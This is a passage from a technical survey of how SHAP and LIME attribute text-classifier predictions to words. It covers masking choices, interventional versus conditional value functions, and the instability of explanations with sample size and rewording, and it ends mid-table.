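4. Continue with whichever group currently has the largest weighted effect on the output.
5. Stop when every group has been split into tokens or the budget runs out. Pass any score still attached to a group down to its tokens.

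That code defaults to a budget of 500 runs. Tessl, a third-party site with notes on version 0.48 of the library, lists the same default for the permutation explainer, which samples orders.

According to SHAP's current documentation, the computation needed for a full calculation grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, instead of exponentially. The steps in the code imply about two-thirds of d² classifier runs for a balanced tree of d tokens, or 170 runs for 16 tokens, 682 for 32 and 10,922 for 128. The default budget therefore covers a short sentence but not a typical review. In a longer text, the explainer never splits some phrases, so their tokens get scores without being tested individually. SHAP's *Partition explainer*, a page from an older version of the documentation, describes this as acceptable for text because a continuous passage can sensibly be credited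 as a whole. That reasoning is weaker if someone then ranks words by their token scores.

Even with an unlimited budget, the results can differ from ordinary Shapley values, because the explainer only considers orders in which the members of a group stay together. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley value of each word is 1/3. If the tree joins the first two words, the pair and the third word get 1/2 each, and each word in the pair gets 1/4. The third word gets twice as much as either of the others solely because of how the tree groups them. In "not bad film" the only interaction is between two words, so every tree gives the ordinary values of +0.3, 0 and 0. According to SHAP's documentation, the results also match for linear models.

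The library calls the grouped scores Owen values, which SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes as Shapley values applied repeatedly to nested groups. A contributor on GitHub argued that scores from this kind of hierarchy should be called Winter values. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library added an option for Winter values to the partition explainer in June 2025, along with a new explainer for user-defined groups.

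### Masks and the base value

SHAP normally replaces hidden tokens instead of deleting them. According to its documentation, the text masker uses the tokenizer's own mask symbol, or "…" if there is none, and can replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask. Each combination of tokens S produces only one masked text, so v(S) is the classifier's output on that text, not an average over a background set.

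This changes the meaning of the base value, which Lundberg and Lee define as the model's average prediction when nothing is known about the input. With the text masker, it is the model's output for a text made up entirely of masks. In SHAP's film review example, the base value for "positive" is 0.437, which is the network's output for a string of masks, not the share of reviews that are positive.

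Kumar and colleagues describe Shapley values as explaining why the model returned this output instead of the base value. They object that an average prediction may not correspond to any realistic case, so the comparison may be one that nobody wants. The objection is stronger for a fully masked text, which no one would submit to the classifier.

The base value also affects the individual scores. If the toy classifier returned 0.6 instead of 0.5 for texts containing neither "not" nor "bad", with every other output unchanged, the SHAP scores would become +0.25 for "not", −0.05 for "bad" and 0 for "film". The score for "bad" would turn negative even though the classifier's output for every text containing "bad" stayed the same.

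### Word pieces and repeated words

Modern classifiers often divide a word into several tokens, so SHAP scores pieces of words. One way to score the whole word is to add up the scores of its tokens, as Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They built a classifier that labels prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe and marks the words responsible. For comparison, they applied SHAP and LIME to ordinary prompt classifiers. With SHAP, they marked a word as unsafe if the total score of all the tokens overlapping it exceeded a threshold tuned on separate data. LIME scored whole words directly, using 1,500 perturbed texts and up to 25 words per explanation.

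Adding the scores of a word's pieces preserves the total, but the sum can differ from the score the word would have had as a single unit. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when two words are both present, and the tokenizer splits one of them into two pieces. If losing either piece makes that word unrecognizable, the output is 1 only when all three tokens are present, so each gets 1/3. The split word then gets 2/3 in total and the other word 1/3, although their roles are identical. Since tokenizers tend to split rare words, this can inflate the scores of rare words in interactions. The partition explainer avoids the problem if its tree joins the pieces to each other first and the budget is large enough, because it then treats the word as one group. Kumar and colleagues found a related effect, in which adding an exact copy of a feature can change the scores of all the others.

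Islam and Surdeanu compared the words each method marked with labels from GPT-4o-mini, a language model they had asked to identify the words that made a prompt unsafe. SHAP agreed with the labels better than LIME in 16 of 18 comparisons. On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the larger classifier trained on the same data had F-scores of 46 with SHAP and 32 with LIME, while their own method reached 80. These scores measure how well the marked words match GPT-4o-mini's labels, not how faithfully they explain the classifier. If a classifier relied on the wrong words, a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly. Their method also had an advantage because it was trained on labels of this kind. They checked its faithfulness by masking the words it marked, but report no such test for SHAP or LIME.

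SHAP and LIME also differ on repeated words, because SHAP scores each position while LIME by default scores each distinct word. For example, a classifier might raise its output by 0.3 if "good" appears at least once in a text. If "good" appears three times, LIME gives the word a score of 0.3 and SHAP gives each occurrence 0.1. If it appears once, both give 0.3. Over these two texts, the average LIME score for "good" is 0.3, but the average of the four SHAP scores is 0.15.

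Users can make the averages more comparable by adding up the SHAP scores of a word's occurrences within each text before averaging over texts. Each text then contributes one number, consistent with the document count m. The sum can still differ from the score the word would get if all its occurrences were removed together, for the same reason as with word pieces.

### Linear models and absent words

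Many text classifiers do not read tokens in sequence but take a vector of word counts or TF-IDF values. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, for example, applies SHAP and LIME to logistic regressions on TF-IDF values that detect hate speech and offensive language in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian. For such a classifier, SHAP can fill in the unknown features from a background set. If the model is linear and the features are independent, no sampling of orders is necessary. Learning the value of feature j changes the output by the same amount whatever else is known, so its score is

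φⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ in the background set)

where wⱼ is the model's coefficient and xⱼ is the feature's value for this text. Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the base value as the model's intercept, b. For the scores to add up to the output, it has to be b plus the sum of each coefficient times its background mean, which is the model's average output on the background set.

The formula applies to every word in the vocabulary, including words that do not occur in the text. This example uses invented coefficients on the log-odds scale, with xⱼ equal to 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is not:

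| Word | Coefficient | Share of background texts with the word | Score when present | Score when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | −2 | 10% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| good | +1 | 60% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| film | +1 | 95% | +0.05 | −0.95 |

A review gets +0.2 for not containing "terrible". The absence of "good" changes the score more than its presence does, because most background reviews contain it. "Film" has the same coefficient as "good" but scores close to zero when present, because almost all background reviews contain it.

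This is consistent with the missingness property because a count of zero is a known feature value, not a missing feature, and the classifier uses it like any other value. The text masker and LIME never score absent words because the masker only hides tokens in the text and LIME only deletes words in it.

With TF-IDF values, even a word that is present in the text can get a score with the opposite sign to its coefficient. If a word has a coefficient of +1, a value of 0.08 in a long review and a background mean of 0.12, its score is −0.04. The word is evidence for "positive" in this classifier, but its value in this review is lower than its average in the background texts.

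The background set therefore affects every score, and a set with too many texts from one class shifts the means. By default, SHAP's partition masker for tabular data uses at most 100 background examples, and since version 0.52 (May 2026) it logs a message when it cuts the set down. A word that occurs in 1% of texts will be missing from a random set of 100 about 37% of the time. Its background mean is then zero, so the word scores zero in any text that lacks it.

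Averages of these scores can also be misleading. A word's signed score averages exactly zero over the whole background set, whatever its coefficient, because the differences from the mean cancel out. In the example above, the average over only the texts that contain the word is the coefficient times the share of background texts without the word. "Good" therefore averages +0.4 and "film" +0.05, although the model gives them equal coefficients.

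LIME's score for a word in such a model depends on how much of the word the text contains. SHAP subtracts a mean, so its score depends on how much more of the word the text contains than the background texts do on average. SHAP's scores also lack LIME's factor of 1.36, because SHAP replaces the TF-IDF values directly and the software does not rescale the other values.

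## What it means for a word to be missing

LIME and SHAP both need the classifier's output for a text in which some words are unknown, but a classifier only accepts complete texts. The explainer therefore has to either delete each missing word or put something in its place. This choice can change a word's score even if the classifier, the text and the formula for combining the outputs stay the same.

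### Four ways to remove a word

The simplest option is to delete the word and close the gap, as LIME does by default. SHAP's text masker replaces the word with a mask token. An explainer can also replace it with a random word, or with a word that is likely in that context according to a language model.

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a message is about California. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "Francisco" and 0.1 otherwise, whether or not "San" is present. The text is "moved to San Francisco", and to keep the example small, only "San" and "Francisco" can be removed. Suppose also that a language model fills in the missing words. It restores "Francisco" 60% of the time when only that word is missing, always restores "San" when only that word is missing, and produces "San Francisco" 5% of the time when both are missing.

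| What fills the gap | Output without "San" | Output without "Francisco" | Output without either | SHAP score of "San" | SHAP score of "Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Mask token | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Random word | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Likely word | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.14 | +0.22 | +0.54 |

The first three methods agree because a random word is almost never "Francisco". They give all the credit to "Francisco", the word the classifier uses. When a language model fills in likely words instead, "San" gets +0.22 because it makes "Francisco" more likely to come next. "Francisco" gets less credit because the language model often restores it when it is missing.

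A real classifier's output may also change because of the gap itself. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a sentiment classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, normally used only to make texts the same length, lowered the probability to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. The comma seems to matter only because the padding token is out of place.

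Kim and colleagues expect the same problem with mask tokens. BERT is a language model trained to fill in masked words, so the mask token appears constantly in its training inputs. But the token never appears in the inputs used to train a classifier built on BERT for its own task.

### The argument that deletion misleads

The argument against deletion is that perturbed texts are unlike the texts in the classifier's training set, and that classifiers behave unpredictably on such texts. If both are true, LIME and SHAP scores partly reflect this unpredictable behaviour, not just how the classifier treats ordinary text.

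In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) tested whether perturbed texts differ from the originals. They looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent texts and that a classifier built on it often takes as input. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they compared BERT's embeddings of the original text, the text without one random sentence, and the text without as many randomly chosen words as that sentence contained. They measured how far one set of embeddings would have to move, on average, to match another (the Wasserstein distance). The distance from the originals was 8.6 when words were removed and 4.1 when a sentence was removed. These distances have no natural scale, so the difference between them is more informative than either number.

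In a second experiment, Rychener and colleagues trained random forests to detect from a text's embedding alone whether part of the text had been removed. They removed either five words or one sentence, and repeated the test with four language models on Wikipedia passages, Amazon reviews, *New York Times* articles and Reddit comments. In all 16 combinations, the forests detected missing words much more accurately than a missing sentence. For most of the language models, accuracy on missing sentences was close to the 50% expected from guessing, but with RoBERTa's embeddings the forests could still detect that a sentence was missing.

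Five words make up less than 4% of the average Wikipedia passage, which has 138 words in about five sentences of roughly 27 words each. LIME removes about half the distinct words on average, so its perturbed texts are presumably much easier to detect than those in the experiment.

This is good evidence that texts with missing words are unusual. A classifier may not handle such texts sensibly, because training doesn't determine what it does with texts unlike those it was trained on. For example, a second invented classifier returns 0.9 if the text contains both "San" and "Francisco", and 0.1 otherwise. If "Francisco" never occurs without "San" in the training texts, this classifier gives the same outputs as the first one on all of them, so both fit the training data equally well.

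| Classifier | Deletion: "San" | Deletion: "Francisco" | Likely words: "San" | Likely words: "Francisco" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs only "Francisco" | 0 | +0.8 | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Needs both words | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.22 | +0.54 |

Deleting words distinguishes the two classifiers, but replacing them with likely words does not, because the language model never produces "Francisco" without "San". Whether this counts for or against deletion depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who only cares about ordinary messages may see the difference as an accident of training, but an explanation of what the classifier computes should show it.

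Rychener and colleagues show how deletion can mislead by imagining a sentiment classifier that is right about every natural text but gives the opposite answer if there is no verb. Removing "was" from "The food was nice" makes the prediction negative, so the explanation would credit "was" with the positive sentiment. Kumar and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this problem with non-text data. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate illegally on realistic cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

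These cases show that such errors are possible, but not that they are common. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how much accuracy ordinary BERT classifiers lose on altered texts. On the original texts, the classifiers were 87.8% accurate for film reviews, 90.9% for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and 69.1% for reading comprehension.

| Change to each text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
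|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | −3.5 points | −4.9 points | −1.1 points |
| One token replaced by BERT | −2.2 points | −4.9 points | −0.2 points |
| About half the tokens deleted, as in LIME | −16.4 points | −25.7 points | −17.9 points |

Deleting one token does little harm, so the argument is weak against methods that delete a single word from the full text. It is stronger against LIME and SHAP, which use texts with many words missing. But the large losses don't all come from unpredictable behaviour. If "not" is missing from "not good", a perfect reader would also misjudge the original review. The experiment can't separate this loss of information from errors that the unnatural text causes.

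### Removing sentences instead

Rychener and colleagues propose removing whole sentences, which leaves the remaining text grammatical and greatly reduces the number of possible versions. A five-sentence passage has only 32. Their method, GUTEK, starts with the versions missing the fewest sentences and fits an unweighted linear regression to the classifier's outputs.

GUTEK was tested on two classifiers that judge whether a passage answers a given question. The sentence that contains the answer serves as the correct explanation. The table shows how well each method identified that sentence for each classifier, scored out of 100.

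| Method | Perturbed texts | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME, word scores added up by sentence | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME, word scores added up by sentence | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |

The comparison favours GUTEK because ten perturbed texts provide much of the available information about five sentences but are far too few to estimate scores for over a hundred words. Rychener and colleagues report that GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 perturbed texts on a random subset, so the small sample may not fully explain GUTEK's advantage. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more natural texts from the effect of having fewer scores to estimate.

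Sentence scores also can't replace word scores for ranking words. In one film review, LIME highlights "worst", while GUTEK highlights a sentence about one of the worst villains the reviewer has seen. The sentence provides useful context but doesn't show which of its words affected the classifier's output. For tweets and other short texts, Rychener and colleagues say that removing words may be the better choice.

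### Filling in likely words

Kim and colleagues keep word scores but replace the missing word with likely alternatives. Their method, input marginalization, averages the classifier's output over the words that could fill the gap:

output without word i = Σ p(w | rest of the text) × f(text with w in place of word i)

The sum Σ runs over candidate words w, f is the classifier's output, and the probabilities p come from BERT. For the text "moved to San Francisco" without "Francisco", this gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, as in the first table. The word's score is the difference in log-odds between the output for the original text and this average. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues use only candidates with a probability above 0.00001.

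They compared the method with replacing words by padding tokens, using film reviews with sentiment labels for individual words. Neutral words, which should matter little, scored 0.053 on average with likely words as replacements and 0.175 with padding. When they replaced the highest-scoring words one at a time, the classifier's confidence fell fastest with their method's ranking.

Pham and colleagues dispute this last result because the test used BERT to replace the words, just as the method did. They repeated the test with a baseline that Kim and colleagues had left out, which scores each word by how much the output changes when the word is deleted. Lower numbers mean confidence fell faster.

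| How the test removes words | Ranking from likely words | Ranking from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |

Each method scores best on the test that removes words the same way the method does, so deletion tests can't easily show whether deletion is a good way to explain a classifier.

Pham and colleagues therefore also tested the rankings by retraining the classifier. They removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of the tokens from every text, trained five new classifiers on what was left and measured their accuracy. If a method finds important words, accuracy should fall sharply. With 10% of the tokens deleted, it fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for the deletion ranking and to 76.2% for the likely-word ranking. None of the other differences between the two methods was statistically significant. The deletion scores also agreed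 better with the words that people had marked as important.

Pham and colleagues trace the weakness of input marginalization to words that are easy to guess. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons" for takeoff, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is missing, and "air" 0.988 when that one is. The replacement is then nearly always the original word, so the output hardly changes and the score is close to zero even if the classifier relies heavily on the word. Scores for these words stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times. This affects many words, because BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

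The same problem arises with "San Francisco". If the language model always put "Francisco" after "San", replacing either word alone would change nothing, and both would score zero in a one-word test. SHAP would still give them credit because it also uses texts in which both are missing.

Filling gaps with likely words worked better in LIME, where many words are missing at once. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill every gap in LIME's perturbed texts with the most probable word, using 1,000 perturbed texts per explanation. The scores did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME's in all three retraining tests, although they agreed slightly less well with the words people had marked. This fits the accuracy results above, since natural replacements can help more when half the text is missing.

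The retraining tests measure how much the highlighted words help a new classifier predict the label, which doesn't directly show whether the original classifier used those words. If two words carry the same information and the original classifier uses only one of them, a method that highlights both could do better in a retraining test than one that correctly highlights only the word used. The improvement to LIME is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the explanations are more faithful.

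### Interventional and conditional value functions

The same disagreement exists for SHAP in general, not only for text. If S is the set of known features, x the case to explain and X a random case from the data, the value function v(S) is usually one of these averages:

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]

Here E means the average, x_S the known values and X_rest the values that fill in the unknown features. The interventional version draws values for the unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. The conditional version draws them only from cases that match the known values. Some papers call the interventional version marginal and the conditional version observational.

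Suppose the first California classifier takes as input a list of which words are present in a message, and the background set has 1,000 messages. Of these, 50 contain "San Francisco", 33 contain "San" without "Francisco", and none contains "Francisco" alone. To find v(S) when only "San" is known, the interventional version marks "San" as present in all 1,000 messages, runs the classifier on each and averages the outputs. The average is 0.14 because only 50 messages contain "Francisco". The conditional version averages over only the 83 messages that contain "San" and gets 0.58. The interventional scores are 0 for "San" and +0.76 for "Francisco". The conditional scores are about +0.22 for "San" and +0.54 for "Francisco".

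If the features are independent, the two versions give the same scores. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but KernelSHAP assumes independence to make the calculation practical, so it estimates the interventional one.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that this approximation is itself the right definition. Its example has two binary features that are always equal, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. If both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The interventional version gives the whole 0.5 to the first feature, while the conditional version gives 0.25 to each, even though the model ignores the second. The Shapley property that a feature without an effect scores zero still holds, because it refers to effects on v(S), and under the conditional version, learning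 the second feature's value does change v(S).

Janzing and colleagues argue that a model's inputs cause its output, however the features influence one another in the outside world. To find out what an input does, one should therefore set it to a value and leave the others as they were, as in an experiment. The paper shows that the interventional average is the expected result of this experiment, and it can be calculated without knowing those influences.

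Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends this argument with a formula for a linear model of two standardized features with correlation ρ. If the model ignores the first feature and gives the second a coefficient β, the first feature's conditional score is (ρ/2) × β × its value. Rozenfeld objects that the conditional score treats a correlation as if one feature caused the other. He accepts that the interventional version can require the model's output for impossible cases, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence, but regards this as a practical problem that is at least partly fixable.

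*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) makes the best case for the conditional version. It starts from the idea that v(S) should be close to the model's output for this case when only the features in S are known. The conditional average is the guess that minimizes the expected squared error. Knowing that a message contains "San" helps in guessing whether it contains "Francisco", and the conditional average uses that information. Real features are rarely independent, so the interventional version relies on outputs for unrealistic cases.

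Aas and colleagues estimated the conditional distributions in several ways and compared the results with KernelSHAP in simulations. In a simulation with three features and a linear model, all of their methods were more accurate than KernelSHAP once the correlation between features exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also experimented on linear models and found the interventional version more accurate. These results don't conflict, because each group measured errors against its own definition of the correct score. They show how much the two definitions differ but don't establish which one is right.

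Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. With d features, the conditional version requires the user to estimate up to 2ᵈ different distributions with another model. A language model can do this for text, but its mistakes affect the scores. The conditional scores also depend on which features the user includes. The first California classifier never reads "San", so a user could reasonably leave it out of the explanation. "Francisco" would then score +0.76 instead of +0.54 for the same classifier. Similarly, two fairness audits of one model could produce different numbers depending on whether they include a near-copy of a sensitive feature.

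The interventional version avoids this problem but needs the model's outputs for cases that can't occur. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model has three features, and the third is the product of the other two. Changing one feature alone produces a case that breaks this rule, and the training data doesn't determine the model's output for that case.

### True to the model or true to the data

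*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that neither version is best in general. The interventional version is "true to the model" and suits questions about what a particular model does, while the conditional version is "true to the data" and suits questions about the process that generated the data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the interventional version with a bank's decision to refuse a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a better answer from this model. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and changed up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking credited features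 that the model barely used, and changing those had little effect on the prediction.

The test's design nearly guarantees this result, because a feature's interventional score in a linear model equals the change in log-odds when the feature moves to the average. The test still measures what an applicant would want to know, as long as the applicant can change one feature without affecting the others.

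Chen and colleagues illustrate the conditional version with an example from biology. Researchers who study which genes affect a patient's response to a cancer drug aren't interested in one particular model. The paper used real gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. It then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because the conditional scores also assigned importance to genes that the Lasso had dropped.

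Changing the model had a similar effect. An elastic net, a form of regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated features, recovered more of the true genes than the Lasso when Chen and colleagues used interventional scores for both. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours to prepare. The conditional version may therefore not be the most practical choice even for questions about the data. Chen and colleagues consider the interventional version best for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself.

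Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, object to the labels because conditional scores depend on the model as well as the data. They split each conditional score into a direct effect on the output and an indirect effect through what the feature reveals about other features. In the California example, the +0.22 for "San" is entirely indirect and the +0.54 for "Francisco" is entirely direct. Reporting both parts would prevent a reader from concluding that the classifier uses "San". But the direct part for "Francisco" is smaller than its interventional score of +0.76, so the split doesn't recover the interventional scores.

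### Where word deletion fits

Ordinary word deletion is interventional, because it ignores what can be inferred about the missing words from the remaining ones. Janzing and colleagues describe a simple form of SHAP in which every unknown feature takes its value from one fixed baseline case instead of an average over the data. For a classifier whose only input is which words are present, deletion is this method with an empty text as the baseline. Filling gaps with words that are likely in context is conditional. Anyone who wants to know which words a classifier uses therefore has a reason to prefer deletion, even though it produces strange texts.

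For most other classifiers the fit is imperfect, because deleting a word also changes other inputs. In a classifier that reads tokens in order, every later word moves forward. If the classifier reads at most a fixed number of tokens, such as the 512 in Pham and colleagues' reading comprehension model, deleting words from a longer text brings in words it had not read before. With TF-IDF values, the rescaling raises the values of the remaining words. A word the classifier ignores could then get a nonzero score because removing it changed the position or value of a word the classifier uses.

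Masking each token separately avoids the shift in position, but the mask may be a value that was absent from the classifier's training data. Drawing replacements from background texts, as the interventional formula requires, would use real words but combine them into nonsense. For example, if only "San" is known and the background text is "the acting was poor", the classifier would receive "the acting San poor".

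The causal argument supports changing one input while leaving the others alone, but it doesn't determine what the new value should be. That choice affects the score even when the classifier is simple. "Francisco" scores +0.8 with an empty text as the baseline and +0.76 with the background set of 1,000 messages. The gap would be much wider if most of the background messages were about San Francisco.

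## Instability of a single explanation and the number of perturbed texts

Even after someone has decided how to remove words, two explanations of the same prediction often differ. LIME and most forms of SHAP try only a random sample of the possible perturbed texts, and a new sample gives new scores. Researchers call this instability, but they use the word for three different kinds of change:

- The scores change when someone reruns the explainer with a new random seed, the number that determines the random draws.
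- The scores change when someone uses a different number of perturbed texts, n.
- The scores change when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning.

Changing the seed or n reveals sampling error, which would disappear if the explainer could test every combination of words. The classifier may process a reworded text differently, so an explanation that changes with the wording could be accurate.

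### How sampling error depends on n

The toy text "not bad film" shows how quickly sampling error shrinks. The word "bad" changes the output by +0.4 in half of the orders and −0.4 in the other half, so its correct SHAP score is 0. If the explainer draws r orders at random, its estimate has a standard error (the typical distance from the correct value) of

0.4 / √r

That is 0.18 for five orders, 0.04 for 100 and 0.02 for 400. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

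An error of this size can change the ranking. The correct score of "not" is +0.3, but with five orders "bad" ranks above it in 19% of runs. This happens in 6% of runs with 20 orders and almost never with 100.

For a fixed number of classifier runs, the error grows roughly with the square root of the text's length. With 500 runs, the explainer can try 125 orders of a three-word text but only about five of a 100-word text.

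LIME estimates all its scores together by regression, but its error also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error depends on σ, the typical gap between the classifier's output and the surrogate model's prediction, and on how much a word's presence varies independently of the other words. For a long text, with all perturbed texts weighted equally, this variance averages 1/6, which gives a standard error of √6 × σ/√n, or about 2.4σ/√n. The default bandwidth raises it to about 2.9σ/√n because it gives some perturbed texts little weight. These estimates treat the gaps as random noise and ignore the ridge penalty and the selection of K words.

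The next table applies the formula to two words whose scores would be 0.05 and 0.04 with unlimited perturbed texts. It uses an assumed σ of 0.2.

| Perturbed texts (n) | Standard error of each score | Chance of ranking the two words in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.026 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 19% |
| 20,000 | 0.004 | 4% |

Text length also matters, although it does not appear in this formula. A probability can't change by more than 1, so a longer text usually spreads the effect over more words, and the differences between their scores get smaller. If the error stays the same, more of those differences become too small to distinguish from it. A longer text also has more words that could reach the top five by chance.

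### LIME with 1,000 to 7,000 perturbed texts

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, tested how much LIME's explanations of real classifiers depend on n, the number of perturbed texts. They trained each of three neural networks (BERT and its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT) on three collections of texts. They compared explanations based on 1,000 to 7,000 perturbed texts with one based on the default of 5,000.

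| Texts | Average length | Mean similarity to the default explanation | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts labelled for gender bias | 11 tokens | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Descriptions of symptoms labelled with a diagnosis | 29 tokens | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 230 tokens | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The long reviews had the least stable explanations, as the square-root calculation would suggest. But the collections differ in more than length, and explanations of the 29-token texts were slightly more stable than those of the 11-token texts.

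The paper doesn't name the similarity measure behind these percentages. It is probably rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Burger and colleagues chose for their main experiments. RBO looks at the top word of each list, then the top two, the top three and so on. If Aₖ is the share of words that the two top-k lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

where p is a setting between 0 and 1. The smaller p is, the more the top of the list counts. With p = 0.5, swapping the first two words of a list lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.5, while swapping the fourth and fifth lowers it only to 0.98. The Jaccard index, a simpler measure that divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either list, would be 1 in both cases. So if the measure was RBO, a similarity of 71.5% does not mean that 28.5% of the words changed.

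The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of n. LIME's scores approach the same limits as n grows, so changing n should cause little systematic change in which words score highest, apart from the ridge penalty's greater influence in small samples. The explanations probably differ mainly because each one, including the default used for comparison, has its own sampling error.

Burger and colleagues found that the explanations became more stable as n increased, with diminishing returns. For the film reviews, small changes in n still made a large difference below about 4,000 perturbed texts, while explanations of the shorter texts were stable with far fewer. They could not test values of n much above the default because of computing time. The square-root rule suggests that the returns would keep diminishing, since increasing n from 5,000 to 7,000 reduces the standard error by only 15%.

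Burger and colleagues use these results to criticize an earlier experiment by Sinha and colleagues (2021), who reworded texts and reported that LIME's explanations were unstable. That experiment used n = 500, which by the square-root rule makes the sampling error about three times as large as it is with the default n. Burger and colleagues argue that the experiment therefore greatly overestimated LIME's instability. It also allowed changes to the words that LIME ranked highest, and replacing those naturally changes the explanation.

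Their results come from the ELI5 implementation, which weights perturbed texts differently from the original LIME software, so the sample sizes that worked for them may not carry over exactly.

### KernelSHAP with different seeds

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran a cleaner experiment in which only the seed changed. They used KernelSHAP to explain a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp reviews, with five seeds for each number of perturbed texts. They did the same for 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares pairs of runs. A rank correlation of 1 means both runs put the tokens in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

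| Perturbed texts | Reviews: rank correlation | Reviews: shared tokens in top 5 | Reviews: seconds per text | Sentence pairs: rank correlation | Sentence pairs: shared tokens in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.1 |

According to Yang and colleagues, studies typically use 25, 200 or 2,000 perturbed texts. With 200, two runs on the same review agree on only about one of the five most important tokens. Even with 2,000, the correlation for reviews is just below 0.40, the level Yang and colleagues consider acceptable.

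A budget of 25 perturbed texts is too small for most reviews because they have more than 25 tokens, so the regression doesn't have enough data to give each token its own score. Stability also falls with length at larger budgets, and it had already fallen considerably by 20 tokens.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because short phrases can have a large effect on the label. An accurate estimate needs perturbed texts that contain those phrases, and a random sample may miss them because a long text has so many word combinations. The toy classifier is a small example of this problem, since its output depends on whether "not" and "bad" are both present.

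The average squared difference between two sets of scores, a common measure of error, can be small even when the explanations are unstable. For reviews with 25 perturbed texts, it rounded to 0.00 although the rankings were almost unrelated. This can happen when all the scores are close to zero, because the differences between them are then small even if their order is random.

Yang and colleagues also estimated the scores from 25 random orders of adding the tokens. For reviews, the rank correlation between runs was 0.84, compared with 0.63 for KernelSHAP with 8,000 perturbed texts, but two runs shared only 3.4 of the top five tokens, compared with 3.7 for KernelSHAP. For sentence pairs, the rank correlation was 0.75, about the same as KernelSHAP's 0.76, and two runs shared 3.5 of the top five tokens, compared with 4.1 for KernelSHAP. This method was also slower, taking 184 seconds per review.

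### Rewording the text

Burger and colleagues built a search algorithm called XAIFooler to see how far rewording can change an explanation. It replaces words with close synonyms, one at a time, and keeps the replacements that change LIME's explanation most. The classifier must still predict the same class, and the algorithm may not replace the words that LIME ranked highest. It can change up to a tenth of the words, or three in a short text.

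In one example, the classifier diagnoses peptic ulcers from a description of symptoms. XAIFooler changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The diagnosis stayed the same, but "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh place in the explanation.

Some of this change would have happened without any rewording. Burger and colleagues also reran LIME on the unchanged texts, which shows how much of the difference sampling error can explain. The ranges in this table are across the three classifiers.

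| Texts | Perturbed texts (n) | Words compared | Still in the list after a rerun | Still in the list after rewording |
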